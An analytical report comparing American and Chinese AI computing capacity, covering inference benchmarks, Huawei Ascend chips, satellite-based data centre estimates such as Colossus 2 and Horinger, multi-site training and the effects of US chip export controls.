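Inference performance depends on the links between chips as well as on memory bandwidth, because large models run on many chips at once. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for arithmetic, memory and communication between chips.

The index models how much work each chip could do on a fixed workload and compares the result with that of Nvidia's GB300, the version of the B300 used in racks of 72 linked chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the agentic workloads that Epoch modelled. Its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. The links explain part of the difference, because a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of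 a B300 in an eight-chip server, even though both use the same silicon.

AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps, and each step usually repeats most of the text from the steps before it. The system can save time by storing earlier results and moving them to the chip that needs them, so SemiAnalysis treats agentic inference as a test of the whole system, including storage and networking. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, notes large differences in how much arithmetic different agents need for each unit of memory bandwidth and capacity.

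In a separate estimate of the world's inference capacity, Epoch AI imagined running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on all 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s in the world at the end of 2025. For general use, it assumed requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. For agents, it tried inputs of 25,000 and 128,000 tokens with the same output length. Longer inputs need much more prefill per output token, so the fleet's capacity depends on the type of request.

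In November 2026, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Inference capacity per unit of 8-bit computing power therefore rose by about 77%, as newer chips became a larger share of the stock.

Nexithon reports comparisons only between Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI's summaries of the index and the growth estimate don't mention Chinese chips. Neither source gives a score for an Ascend chip there, so we can't use them to compare the two countries directly. The growth rate of 4.6 shouldn't be applied to China either, because Chinese companies can't legally import the Blackwell systems that score so highly.

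For agentic work, the index suggests a larger American lead than bandwidth does. On the index, a B300 in a 72-chip rack equals 25 H100s, so the 541,000 B300s that Nvidia sold from July to September 2025 would equal 13.5 million H100s if buyers installed them all in such racks, or about 7 million in eight-chip servers. China's H20s would together equal 1.8 million H100s, even if each performed as well as its bandwidth suggests. The 25-fold ratio depends on Epoch's modelled workloads, however, and may be much lower for short chats.

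Speed matters too. Nexithon cites test results for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks:

| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 |

Total output is 61 times as high in the second test, but each user gets text at a fifth of the speed and often waits much longer for it to start. A claim about a country's inference capacity means little unless it specifies a minimum speed for each user.

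### Effective compute

All these figures describe what chips could do under stated conditions. Effective compute also accounts for how well real programs use them:

effective compute = peak performance × share of the peak achieved in use

This share differs from the share of time a chip is busy. A chip can run all day and still achieve a small fraction of its peak because it spends much of that time waiting for data.

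Epoch forecasts that Nvidia will produce 26 times as many H100e as Huawei in 2026. If Nvidia's chips reached 40% of their peak and Huawei's reached 30%, Nvidia's output would be 35 times Huawei's in effective compute. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has published a reliable average for either country's chips.

Such an average would be hard to measure because software and storage affect chips' output so much. Nexithon describes a test in which the companies WEKA and Nebius ran the same model on the same eight B300s with and without extra shared storage. The chips produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour with the extra storage. Without it, 60% of their prefill work was recalculating results the system had already produced. Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference software can change performance more than tenfold on identical hardware.

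### Ascend chips in practice

Epoch thinks Huawei's Ascend chips probably achieve a smaller share of their peak performance than Nvidia's do. Developers program Ascends with Huawei's CANN software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA and makes the chips difficult to work with. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

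That failure doesn't show that Ascends can't train models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined documentation for the platform's 4,000 most-downloaded models in May 2026. Zhipu AI was the only notable developer it recorded as disclosing that it trained on Ascends. By then, many reports said DeepSeek was also training on them, but DeepSeek hadn't confirmed this in its model documentation. Few developers disclose their hardware in any detail, so the survey can't show how common Ascend training is.

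DeepSeek's reported plan to install many 950DTs suggests that it expects to rely on Huawei for much of its computing. Their faster memory would make these chips suitable for inference even if training on Ascend chips remained difficult.

In December 2026 the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a more favourable result for inference. It said its M4 model produced 1,589 tokens a second per chip on the 950DT, matching rival models on the GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). The 950DT has half the GB300's bandwidth and a fifth of its 8-bit arithmetic speed. M4 stores part of its KV cache on solid-state drives to make up for limited HBM.

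MiniMax's result shows that Chinese developers can design models around the weaknesses of Huawei's hardware. It doesn't show that the two chips are equally good, because MiniMax compared different models, and a model that reads half as much data for each token can run as fast on a chip with half the bandwidth. A fair test would run the same model on both chips, with the same prompts and minimum speed. SemiAnalysis runs such tests for agentic inference, but lists no Ascends among its hardware.

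Huawei also compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's system links 72 in one rack.

| System | Chips | Arithmetic (H100e) | Memory bandwidth (in H100s) | Link speed per chip (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384, with 910Cs | 384 | about 300 | about 370 | 400 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 72 | about 180 | about 170 | 900 |

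The Huawei system can do more total arithmetic and has more total bandwidth, but it uses over five times as many chips, and each has a slower link to the others. How much these drawbacks matter depends on the model. Many large models contain separate groups of weights called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips makes more memory available, and the messages between chips are small.

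Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 chips in the last quarter of 2026. At that size, the system can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. Data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links, which may be congested, so performance depends on software that keeps most communication between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge the network, and Epoch doesn't think real workloads provide enough evidence to conclude that larger systems make up for its weaker chips.

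### Why a fleet has no fixed split

Most AI chips can do both training and inference, so a country's training capacity and inference capacity are largely measures of the same chips, and the country can't use both in full at once. The two capacities are becoming more distinct as manufacturers design chips for particular stages, such as Huawei's 950PR and Nvidia's Rubin CPX for prefill.

Actual use is a better guide to the split than the hardware is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the computing power that leading developers use for research, training and inference, whoever owns the chips. These are the estimates for five American developers in December 2025:

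| Developer | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use chips for other products, and Google uses some for cloud customers. OpenAI is easier to estimate because it has disclosed its electrical capacity, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

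When Epoch AI announced the data in September 2026, it described a split only for OpenAI. OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. If the equal split still applied in December 2025, each half would have been about 870,000 H100e.

R&D is broader than training, however. Most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, not the final training runs for its models. Some training also involves inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so memory bandwidth can limit part of training too.

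OpenAI's split doesn't apply to all American chips, because many of them run advertising systems, business software or other companies' models. It would fit China even less well, because inference accounts for about three-quarters of the required chips in ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese workloads.

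## The largest cluster compared with the national total

Chips that train a large model together have to exchange results constantly, so a developer can't easily combine chips scattered around a country. A country's largest site is therefore a better guide than its national total to the largest model it can train. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 12 times as much computing power as a campus in Inner Mongolia that may be China's largest. The United States as a whole hosted 7 to 10 times as much computing power as China in mid-2026.

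A site can also contain more chips than one training run can use. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator and are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometres apart), even if no network connects them. The site's total is therefore an upper limit on the size of its largest cluster.

### Measuring a site from satellite images

AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and most large data centres remove it with equipment that is visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a process that goes roughly like this:

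1. Find the site through news reports, permits or company announcements. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation distinguish it from a warehouse.
2. Identify the type of cooling unit, then count the units and their fans.
3. Estimate the IT power, which is the most electricity the computing equipment can draw: IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other equipment.
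4. Work out which chips are inside, from company statements or from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.
5. Divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.
6. Convert the chips to H100e.

Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity. At sites where Epoch had another estimate of power, the cooling method gave between 77% and 118% of that estimate. Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

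The method can go badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious external cooling.

Images can also show whether the equipment is running. Spinning fans leave coloured smears in satellite photographs, and working cooling towers sometimes give off visible vapour. According to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), snow had settled in the fan holes of some coolers at an Alibaba site in Hebei province in December 2025, which suggested that they were off.

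### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Builders began clearing land in three zones in October 2023. Only two later gained enough cooling for AI chips. The table includes Epoch's projections for the next two buildings.

| Date | Building that opens | Total H100e | Total IT power |
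|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | 4 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | 5 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 (estimate) | 2 | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 2028 (estimate) | 6 | 141,000 | 351 MW |

For Building 6, which is still under construction, Epoch used a reported capacity instead of cooling equipment:

1. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips of the Ascend 950 series.
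2. About 76% of the racks in the surrounding Horinger New Area are occupied, so Epoch assumes 76,000 chips.
3. At 0.51 H100e each, they would add about 38,000 H100e.

The 76% is an average for the whole area, not a measurement of Huawei's buildings. If Huawei filled Building 6, the site would gain 12,000 H100e.

A site's estimated computing power can depend more on the type of chip than on the amount of electrical power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists 104,700 Ascend 910Cs and 7,700 older 910Bs at Horinger. The same revision, on 6 November, cut the estimate for Huawei's Wuhu campus from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, although the campus's estimated electrical power fell by only 1%. Epoch had assumed that Wuhu contained only 910Cs, but now thinks most of the chips are H20s, 910Bs and 950PRs.

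Alibaba's site in Hebei has almost the same electrical power as Horinger, at 169 megawatts, but Epoch AI now estimates its computing power at only 32,000 H100e because it probably contains H20s. An earlier Epoch AI dataset listed it at 130,000 H100e, presumably because Epoch AI assumed it held more powerful chips.

### Colossus 2

The company that owns Colossus 2 has disclosed more than Huawei has. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company, described the site in a filing for its stock-market listing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) adds up the chips in three stages:

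| Stage | Nvidia chips added | Server power added | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200s | 210 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 220,000 GB300s | 400 MW | 1,112,000 |

Epoch multiplies server power by 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment, which gives a total of 946 megawatts. The cooling equipment in the images could support about 850 megawatts, and the site's power supply could support about 900. Both figures are within about 10% of the estimate, and neither depends on the company's chip count.

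Epoch counts each "GB200" in the filing as one GPU, although the name can also refer to a module with two. If the filing's GB200s were modules, the power figures would imply only about 950 watts for each GPU and its share of the server, less than the chip alone can draw.

Horinger has about 7% of the computing power estimated for Colossus 2. Most of the difference comes from electricity, because Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much IT power. Colossus 2 also has about 1,180 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 480 at Horinger, a ratio of 2.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives Colossus 2 about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger.

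Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 megawatts, which reduces Horinger's share to 5.5%. Colossus 2's computing power per megawatt has hardly changed.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, call Horinger one of China's largest sites, but it isn't the largest. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) gives 123,000 H100e for another campus in Inner Mongolia, which the data-centre company VNET built and ByteDance possibly uses. That capacity is 8% of the latest figure for Colossus 2.

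| Site | H100e | IT power | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,180 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 MW | 560 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 480 |
| Alibaba, Hebei | 32,000 | 169 MW | 190 |

The Ulanqab estimate is less certain than the one for Colossus 2 because Epoch inferred the chip type from what was available. If the campus holds only 910Cs, it has about 160,000 of them, a quarter of what Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 by SemiAnalysis's count. A customer as large as ByteDance could have that many, but if the campus also uses weaker chips, as Wuhu does, its total computing power would be lower.

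Epoch estimates cost by multiplying IT power by the same $38 billion per gigawatt everywhere, so Horinger and Alibaba's site each come to $6.4 billion. These estimates therefore can't show which country pays more for its computing power.

### Why a list of sites undercounts China

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz and colleagues, added up known sites and reported shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Its list of sites covered only 10% to 20% of world capacity in March 2025.

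The list included only systems that, when they opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. That rule suits a study of large training runs, but it leaves out small data centres. The list contained only 110,000 H100e in China, while Chinese companies had legally bought more than 400,000 H100e from Nvidia by April 2025.

Missing many Chinese chips doesn't necessarily make the list's share for China too low, because the list also missed most American chips. It puts China's share at 15%, higher than the 10% that Epoch AI later found in customs data. The shares are useful as history, but they date from when the largest system was the original Colossus, with 200,000 chips. About 15 months later, Colossus 2 reached 440,000 newer chips, with 5.5 times the peak speed at 16-bit precision. The growth rate Pilz and colleagues had measured, 2.5-fold a year, would have produced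 about a threefold increase.

Epoch's database covers 99 sites and, by its own estimate, 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Coverage of China is probably lower. The campuses at Ulanqab, Horinger, Wuhu and Hebei, and a second Ulanqab campus that Epoch added in November, have a combined 337,000 H100e, or 13% of the Chinese government's total for September 2026. To cover 46% of that total, Epoch would have to find another 870,000 H100e in China, or about seven campuses the size of VNET's.

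There are several reasons to expect such gaps:

- The database mostly covers American sites, though Epoch accepts smaller ones in other countries to make it less lopsided.
- Local permits in the United States often state how many generators a data centre has and how powerful they are. Epoch AI notes that access to such documents varies widely around the world.
- Epoch mostly includes sites that opened in 2024 or later, so it misses many of the A100s and H800s that Chinese companies bought earlier.
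- Many Chinese AI centres are small. The September article by 赛格大道 put their number at 500. If they shared the official total equally, each would have about 5,200 H100e and, at Horinger's efficiency, need only 11 megawatts.

The five largest American sites in Epoch's data have 4.85 million H100e between them, 14 times as much as those five Chinese sites. That ratio overstates the American lead in total computing power, because a larger share of China's chips is in places the database doesn't cover.

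### The reported one-gigawatt centre

A much larger Chinese site may already exist. *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* (Tom's Hardware) describes a centre run by Z.ai, the developer also known as Zhipu AI. The article's source didn't disclose the location, so outside analysts can't look for the centre's cooling equipment.

Horinger has about 112,000 chips and 170 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a gigawatt of IT power would run about 660,000 chips, equal to roughly 480,000 H100e. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in all of 2025, and Epoch expects it to ship 1.5 million in 2026. By this rough estimate, Z.ai would have needed a very large part of Huawei's supply, or many chips from smaller makers, to use a gigawatt.

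The one-gigawatt figure could include cooling and other overheads. Epoch's usual allowance for these would leave about 710 megawatts for computing, enough for 470,000 chips. The figure could also be the capacity the buildings are designed for. According to Tom's Hardware, China can build a one-gigawatt shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

American claims need the same check. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI says the site passed 900 megawatts in June. The gigawatt reported for the Z.ai centre shouldn't be counted as working computing power in a comparison until someone locates the centre and measures its cooling.

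### What one site could train

The computing work in a training run is:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation here is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Multiplying H100e by 1,979 trillion operations per second gives the first two terms together. For VNET's campus at Ulanqab, a 90-day run at an assumed utilisation of 30% works out like this:

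1. 123,000 H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = 2.43 × 10²⁰ operations per second at peak.
2. 30% of that is 7.3 × 10¹⁹.
3. Ninety days contain 7.78 million seconds, so the run would perform 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

The table gives the same calculation for the other sites. For comparison, training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any model in the Epoch data that *Power & grid demand* reproduces. Developers of many newer models haven't disclosed enough to estimate how many operations their training took.

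| Site | 90-day run | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 6.8 × 10²⁷ operations | 7 days |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 80 days |
| Huawei, Horinger | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 121 days |

These runs assume 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most leading developers use for training. At 16 bits, each site would do half as much computation. The 30% is illustrative, and using it for both countries probably overstates the Chinese sites' output, since Blablová and Rahman describe the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and unstable. If Ascends reached only 20%, the gap between Colossus 2 and Ulanqab would grow from 12 times to 18.

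Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers can train on large domestic clusters. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also builds AI models, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If the chips were 910Cs, the cluster had the computing power of about 40,000 H100s, half as much as Horinger.

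The comparison changes much more if it includes sites abroad. Epoch estimates the DayOne campus in Malaysia at 584,000 H100e, almost five times as much as Ulanqab. If one Chinese developer could rent all of it, the gap with Colossus 2 would shrink to a factor of 2.5. But Epoch doesn't know who uses the campus, and renting at that scale now falls under the American rule of November 2026.

### How much the largest site matters

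A smaller site can partly compensate by training for longer. Ulanqab could match a 90-day run at Colossus 2 in about three years, but the resulting model would probably be out of date by then. Site size therefore limits the largest competitive model in practice, even though it doesn't strictly limit the number of operations.

Sites are also easier to check than totals. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the area of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, at more than 450 football pitches, and nobody can hide a project that size from satellites. A national total depends on what share of smuggling is detected, which nobody has measured.

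The two main trackers disagree about some large sites. Epoch found that Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, would be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Outsiders can't easily find out why. SemiAnalysis sells its model to clients, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to interpret satellite images.

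The national total matters more than the largest cluster for nearly everything except the largest training run. Developers also need chips to run experiments and serve users. In 2024, OpenAI used more computing power for experiments than for its final training runs. The total also determines how many companies can compete. Microsoft's site in Atlanta is only the fifth largest in the United States, but at 769,000 H100e it is more than six times as powerful as VNET's at Ulanqab. If China put all its chips in one place, it could have a site larger than Colossus 2, but it would have no chips left for any other developer or for most users.

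The owner of the largest site does not necessarily use all of it for one model. Anthropic and Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, share Colossus 2 with the SpaceX subsidiary that owns it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that operators can divide a data centre among many jobs and customers.

### The computing power one developer controls

For predicting who can build the best models, the most useful measure is often the computing power available to a single developer, wherever it is and whoever owns it. Epoch AI estimates these shares of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025:

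| Developers | Share of the world's running computing power |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10–15% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 15–20% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 20–30% |
| Those three plus Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab | probably under half |

Each range partly reflects uncertainty about how many chips were running. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e would be 11% of 16 million if installation took three months, or 14% of 12 million if it took six. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's computing power, but Epoch AI guesses that their AI labs used only about half of that.

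At the end of 2025, OpenAI had almost four times as much computing power as the largest site in the world. Anthropic had about 500,000 H100e at New Carlisle, less than half of its total. Judging either company by its largest site would miss most of the computing power it could use for experiments and customers. Anthropic has since added capacity by agreeing to rent space in a rival's data centres, taking all of the original Colossus and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

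Comparable estimates for Chinese developers don't exist. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). They would provide about 81,000 H100e, the same as Horinger, or less than 5% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. DeepSeek may also have other chips or rent some, so this isn't an estimate of its total computing power.

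### Training across several sites

The largest site would matter less if developers could train one model across several sites. Each site would train its own copy on different data, and the sites would regularly combine what the copies had learned. The main difficulty is the amount of data the sites have to exchange.

For a model with a trillion parameters, an update that takes two bytes per parameter is two terabytes. A link that carries one terabit per second needs 16 seconds to send it. If every training step takes 10 seconds and the sites wait for an exchange after each one, their chips work only 38% of the time. Exchanging updates every 100 steps instead raises that to 98%, but the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same number of operations.

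Google appears to be furthest ahead in training models across several data centres. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), writing for SemiAnalysis, ranked the original Colossus as the largest single cluster in operation, but called Google the "master of multi-datacenter-training". The locations of Google's data centres fit that description. By June 2026 it had about 510,000 H100e at four sites around Omaha and Lincoln in Nebraska and Council Bluffs in Iowa, according to Epoch AI. Its largest site, in Oklahoma, had 310,000. If the four sites can train one model together, counting only the largest site understates the computing power Google can use to train a model by at least 200,000 H100e.

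In December 2025 China activated a network for the same purpose, which links 40 cities and reportedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. Introl, which sells data-centre services, says the system appears to work. The percentage means little without the size of the model, the number of chips and how often the sites exchanged updates. As the example shows, chips can be busy 98% of the time under favourable settings, so the figure doesn't prove that a leading model could be trained this way.

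If the claim held for a full-scale run, Ulanqab and Horinger together could perform about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days before subtracting the 2% loss, 66% more than Ulanqab alone. Their owners would have to cooperate, since Huawei owns the chips at Horinger and ByteDance may own those at Ulanqab. American companies could link their sites too. Even if each country could train on every chip it hosts, the United States would have 7 to 10 times as much computing power as China for one run, a little less than the 12-fold gap between their largest sites.

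## What the estimates show about export controls

After the United States tightened its chip export controls in October 2023, Chinese companies bought far more Nvidia chips than before but got only slightly more computing power from them. In the four quarters before the change, they bought about 208,000 A800s and H800s, equivalent to 132,000 H100s. In 2024, they bought 963,000 H20s, equivalent to 144,000 H100s.

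### Sales before and after each rule

The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for the chips Nvidia designed for China. The last column compares them with all the computing power Nvidia sold worldwide in that quarter.

| Quarter | Models | Chips | H100e | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | A800 | 28,000 | 9,000 | 12% |
| Q1 2023 | A800, H800 | 37,000 | 17,000 | 18% |
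| Q2 2023 | A800, H800 | 59,000 | 41,000 | 19% |
| Q3 2023 | A800, H800 | 85,000 | 66,000 | 19% |
| Q4 2023 | A800, H800 | 29,000 | 23,000 | 5% |
| Q1 2024 | H20 | 139,000 | 21,000 | 4% |
| Q2 2024 | H20 | 224,000 | 33,000 | 5% |
| Q3 2024 | H20 | 274,000 | 41,000 | 5% |
| Q4 2024 | H20 | 325,000 | 49,000 | 4% |

Sales in the last quarter of 2023 were about a third of those in the previous quarter, as would be expected if they had stopped completely at the end of October. China's share of Nvidia's computing power then fell from 19% to between 4% and 5%. Its share of revenue fell less, from 19% to about 13%, because the H20 offered so little computing power for its price.

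The second stop came in April 2025, when the US government restricted the H20. Subtracting Epoch's figures through March from ChinaTalk's total leaves about 171,000 H20s for the rest of 2025, less than half the 362,000 (54,000 H100e) that Nvidia sold in the first three months.

These figures show the size of the changes better than their exact timing. Epoch AI infers the A800 and H800 numbers from China's share of Nvidia's revenue because Nvidia never published sales of either chip. It also spreads the figures for Nvidia's fiscal quarters over calendar quarters, which end in different months.

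### Huawei overtakes Nvidia

Huawei produced an estimated 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025 (You et al.). Nvidia sold about 144,000 and 80,000 H100e of H20s in the same years. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's lead to the pause in H20 exports, but its own numbers suggest that Huawei would have taken the lead anyway. If Nvidia had kept selling 54,000 H100e of H20s every quarter, its official sales to China since 2022 would have reached about 540,000 H100e by the end of 2025, less than the 710,000 that Huawei produced in 2024 and 2025 alone.

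Epoch's quarterly data can't show whether Huawei sped up after April 2025, because they divide each year's total evenly across its four quarters. Huawei's figure is 45,000 H100e in every quarter of 2024, and the 132,000 that Voronoi lists for the last quarter of 2025 is one-fourth of that year's total.

Nvidia still led China's 2025 market by number of chips. IDC counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards, or 55% of the total, according to Tom's Hardware. That is four times the number of H20s in Epoch's data for the year, so IDC's count probably includes many weaker cards.

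### More smuggling, and probably more renting

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power tripled from 2024 to 2025, partly because more of the chips were Blackwells. Epoch thinks changes in export controls explain part of the growth, but it can't confirm this with its model, which has a built-in assumption that dealers could sell more during the months when the H20 was restricted.

The Financial Times' report of more than $1 billion in sales during those months is better evidence. Epoch converts that to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Nvidia had been selling H20s totaling 54,000 H100e each quarter, so smugglers may have delivered about four-fifths as much computing power as the restriction removed. The black market existed before the restriction, so some of those chips would have reached China anyway.

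Nobody has a quarterly series for rented chips. ChinaTalk and King each estimated the total once, in the spring of 2026. The known deals by INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance became public after the H20 restriction, which is consistent with a switch to renting but doesn't prove one. Renting also gave these companies access to Blackwells, which they couldn't have bought legally even before April 2025.

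### Why a fall in sales doesn't measure a rule's effect

Buyers order early when they expect a ban. This raises sales before the rule and lowers them afterwards, even if the total over several years hardly changes. Chinese companies stocked up this way on Samsung's memory in December 2024. If they did the same with the H800 in 2023, the 19% share overstates normal demand.

China's own policy makes the H20 figures harder to interpret. The American restriction alone explains the missing sales for only about four months, until the US government began issuing licences in August 2025. After that, Beijing discouraged purchases, so both governments were limiting the trade.

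China's share of the world's computing power can also fall while its stock grows. Epoch's data for Nvidia and Google add up to a world stock of about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2023. Chinese companies owned about 180,000 of that, or 12%, not counting Huawei chips, for which the data start in 2024. By the end of 2025 they owned 1.05 million, or just over 5%. Their stock grew almost sixfold while the world's grew more than twelvefold, mostly because American companies spent so much.

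McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and thinks the main reason is that Chinese companies couldn't get enough chips. They may also have had less money to spend. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But a shortage of chips can reduce revenue, so the revenue gap doesn't show how many chips Chinese companies would have bought if more had been available.

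### What China might have bought without controls

Any estimate of the controls' effect needs an assumption about what would have happened without them. A simple one is that Chinese companies would have kept the 19% share of Nvidia's computing power that they had in mid-2023:

1. Nvidia sold about 3.3 million H100e in 2024, by Epoch's quarterly data.
2. Epoch estimates that it shipped almost three times as much in 2025, or roughly 9.6 million, for a total of 12.9 million over the two years.
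3. A 19% share would have been about 2.5 million.
4. Chinese companies legally bought 224,000 H100e of H20s, so the gap is about 2.2 million.

Adding 2.2 million H100e to official purchases would have tripled what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, to 3.3 million. If Nvidia couldn't have made more chips, other buyers would have received fewer. American companies own about 70% of the Nvidia computing power sold, so they would have received about 1.5 million fewer H100e. Their lead in ownership would have been about 4 to 1 instead of at least 15 to 1.

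The effect on accessible compute is much smaller, because Chinese companies smuggled or rented chips they couldn't buy. The table uses other shares and then subtracts ChinaTalk's figures for smuggled and rented chips, a total of about 1.5 million H100e. Before the controls, Chinese companies bought 10% to 20% of Nvidia's A100s, and McGuire puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue in that period at 20% to 25%.

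| China's share of Nvidia's computing power | Purchases in 2024–25 | Gap from actual H20 sales | Gap after subtracting smuggled and rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million H100e | 1.1 million | −0.4 million |
| 19% | 2.5 million | 2.2 million | 0.7 million |
| 25% | 3.2 million | 3.0 million | 1.5 million |

At 10%, smuggling and renting more than made up for the lost purchases. The last column probably understates the effect of the controls, because it assumes that Chinese companies would have rented nothing abroad without them. Some would have rented anyway, since American developers face no controls and still rent most of their chips.

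The 19% assumption also implies that Chinese companies would have spent about $40 billion on Nvidia's AI chips between February 2024 and October 2025, compared with the almost $18 billion they spent on H20s. A more cautious assumption is that they would have spent the same amount on H100s instead. At $28,000 each, $18 billion would have bought about 640,000 H100s, with almost three times the total computing power of the H20s.

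AMD estimated the annual impact of the April 2025 restriction on its MI308X chip at $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion, according to You and colleagues. At $12,000 per chip, that is 125,000 to 150,000 chips, about four times as many as AMD sold to China that year. A company's forecast of lost sales is more direct evidence than a past market share, but this forecast assumes that Beijing would have let the chips in.

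### Three forecasts for 2026

Forecasters faced the same problem in reverse when the US government decided to allow H200 exports. Two of the best-known analyses came from opponents of the sales. The Institute for Progress argues for restricting powerful chips, and McGuire helped design the controls and wants to keep them.

IFP modelled nine scenarios with different levels of Chinese demand. It assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Blackwells, and that the money would buy 70% as much computing power. It also assumed that the Chinese government would add up to $15 billion in subsidies. In some scenarios Nvidia couldn't increase production, so every sale to China left fewer chips for American buyers.

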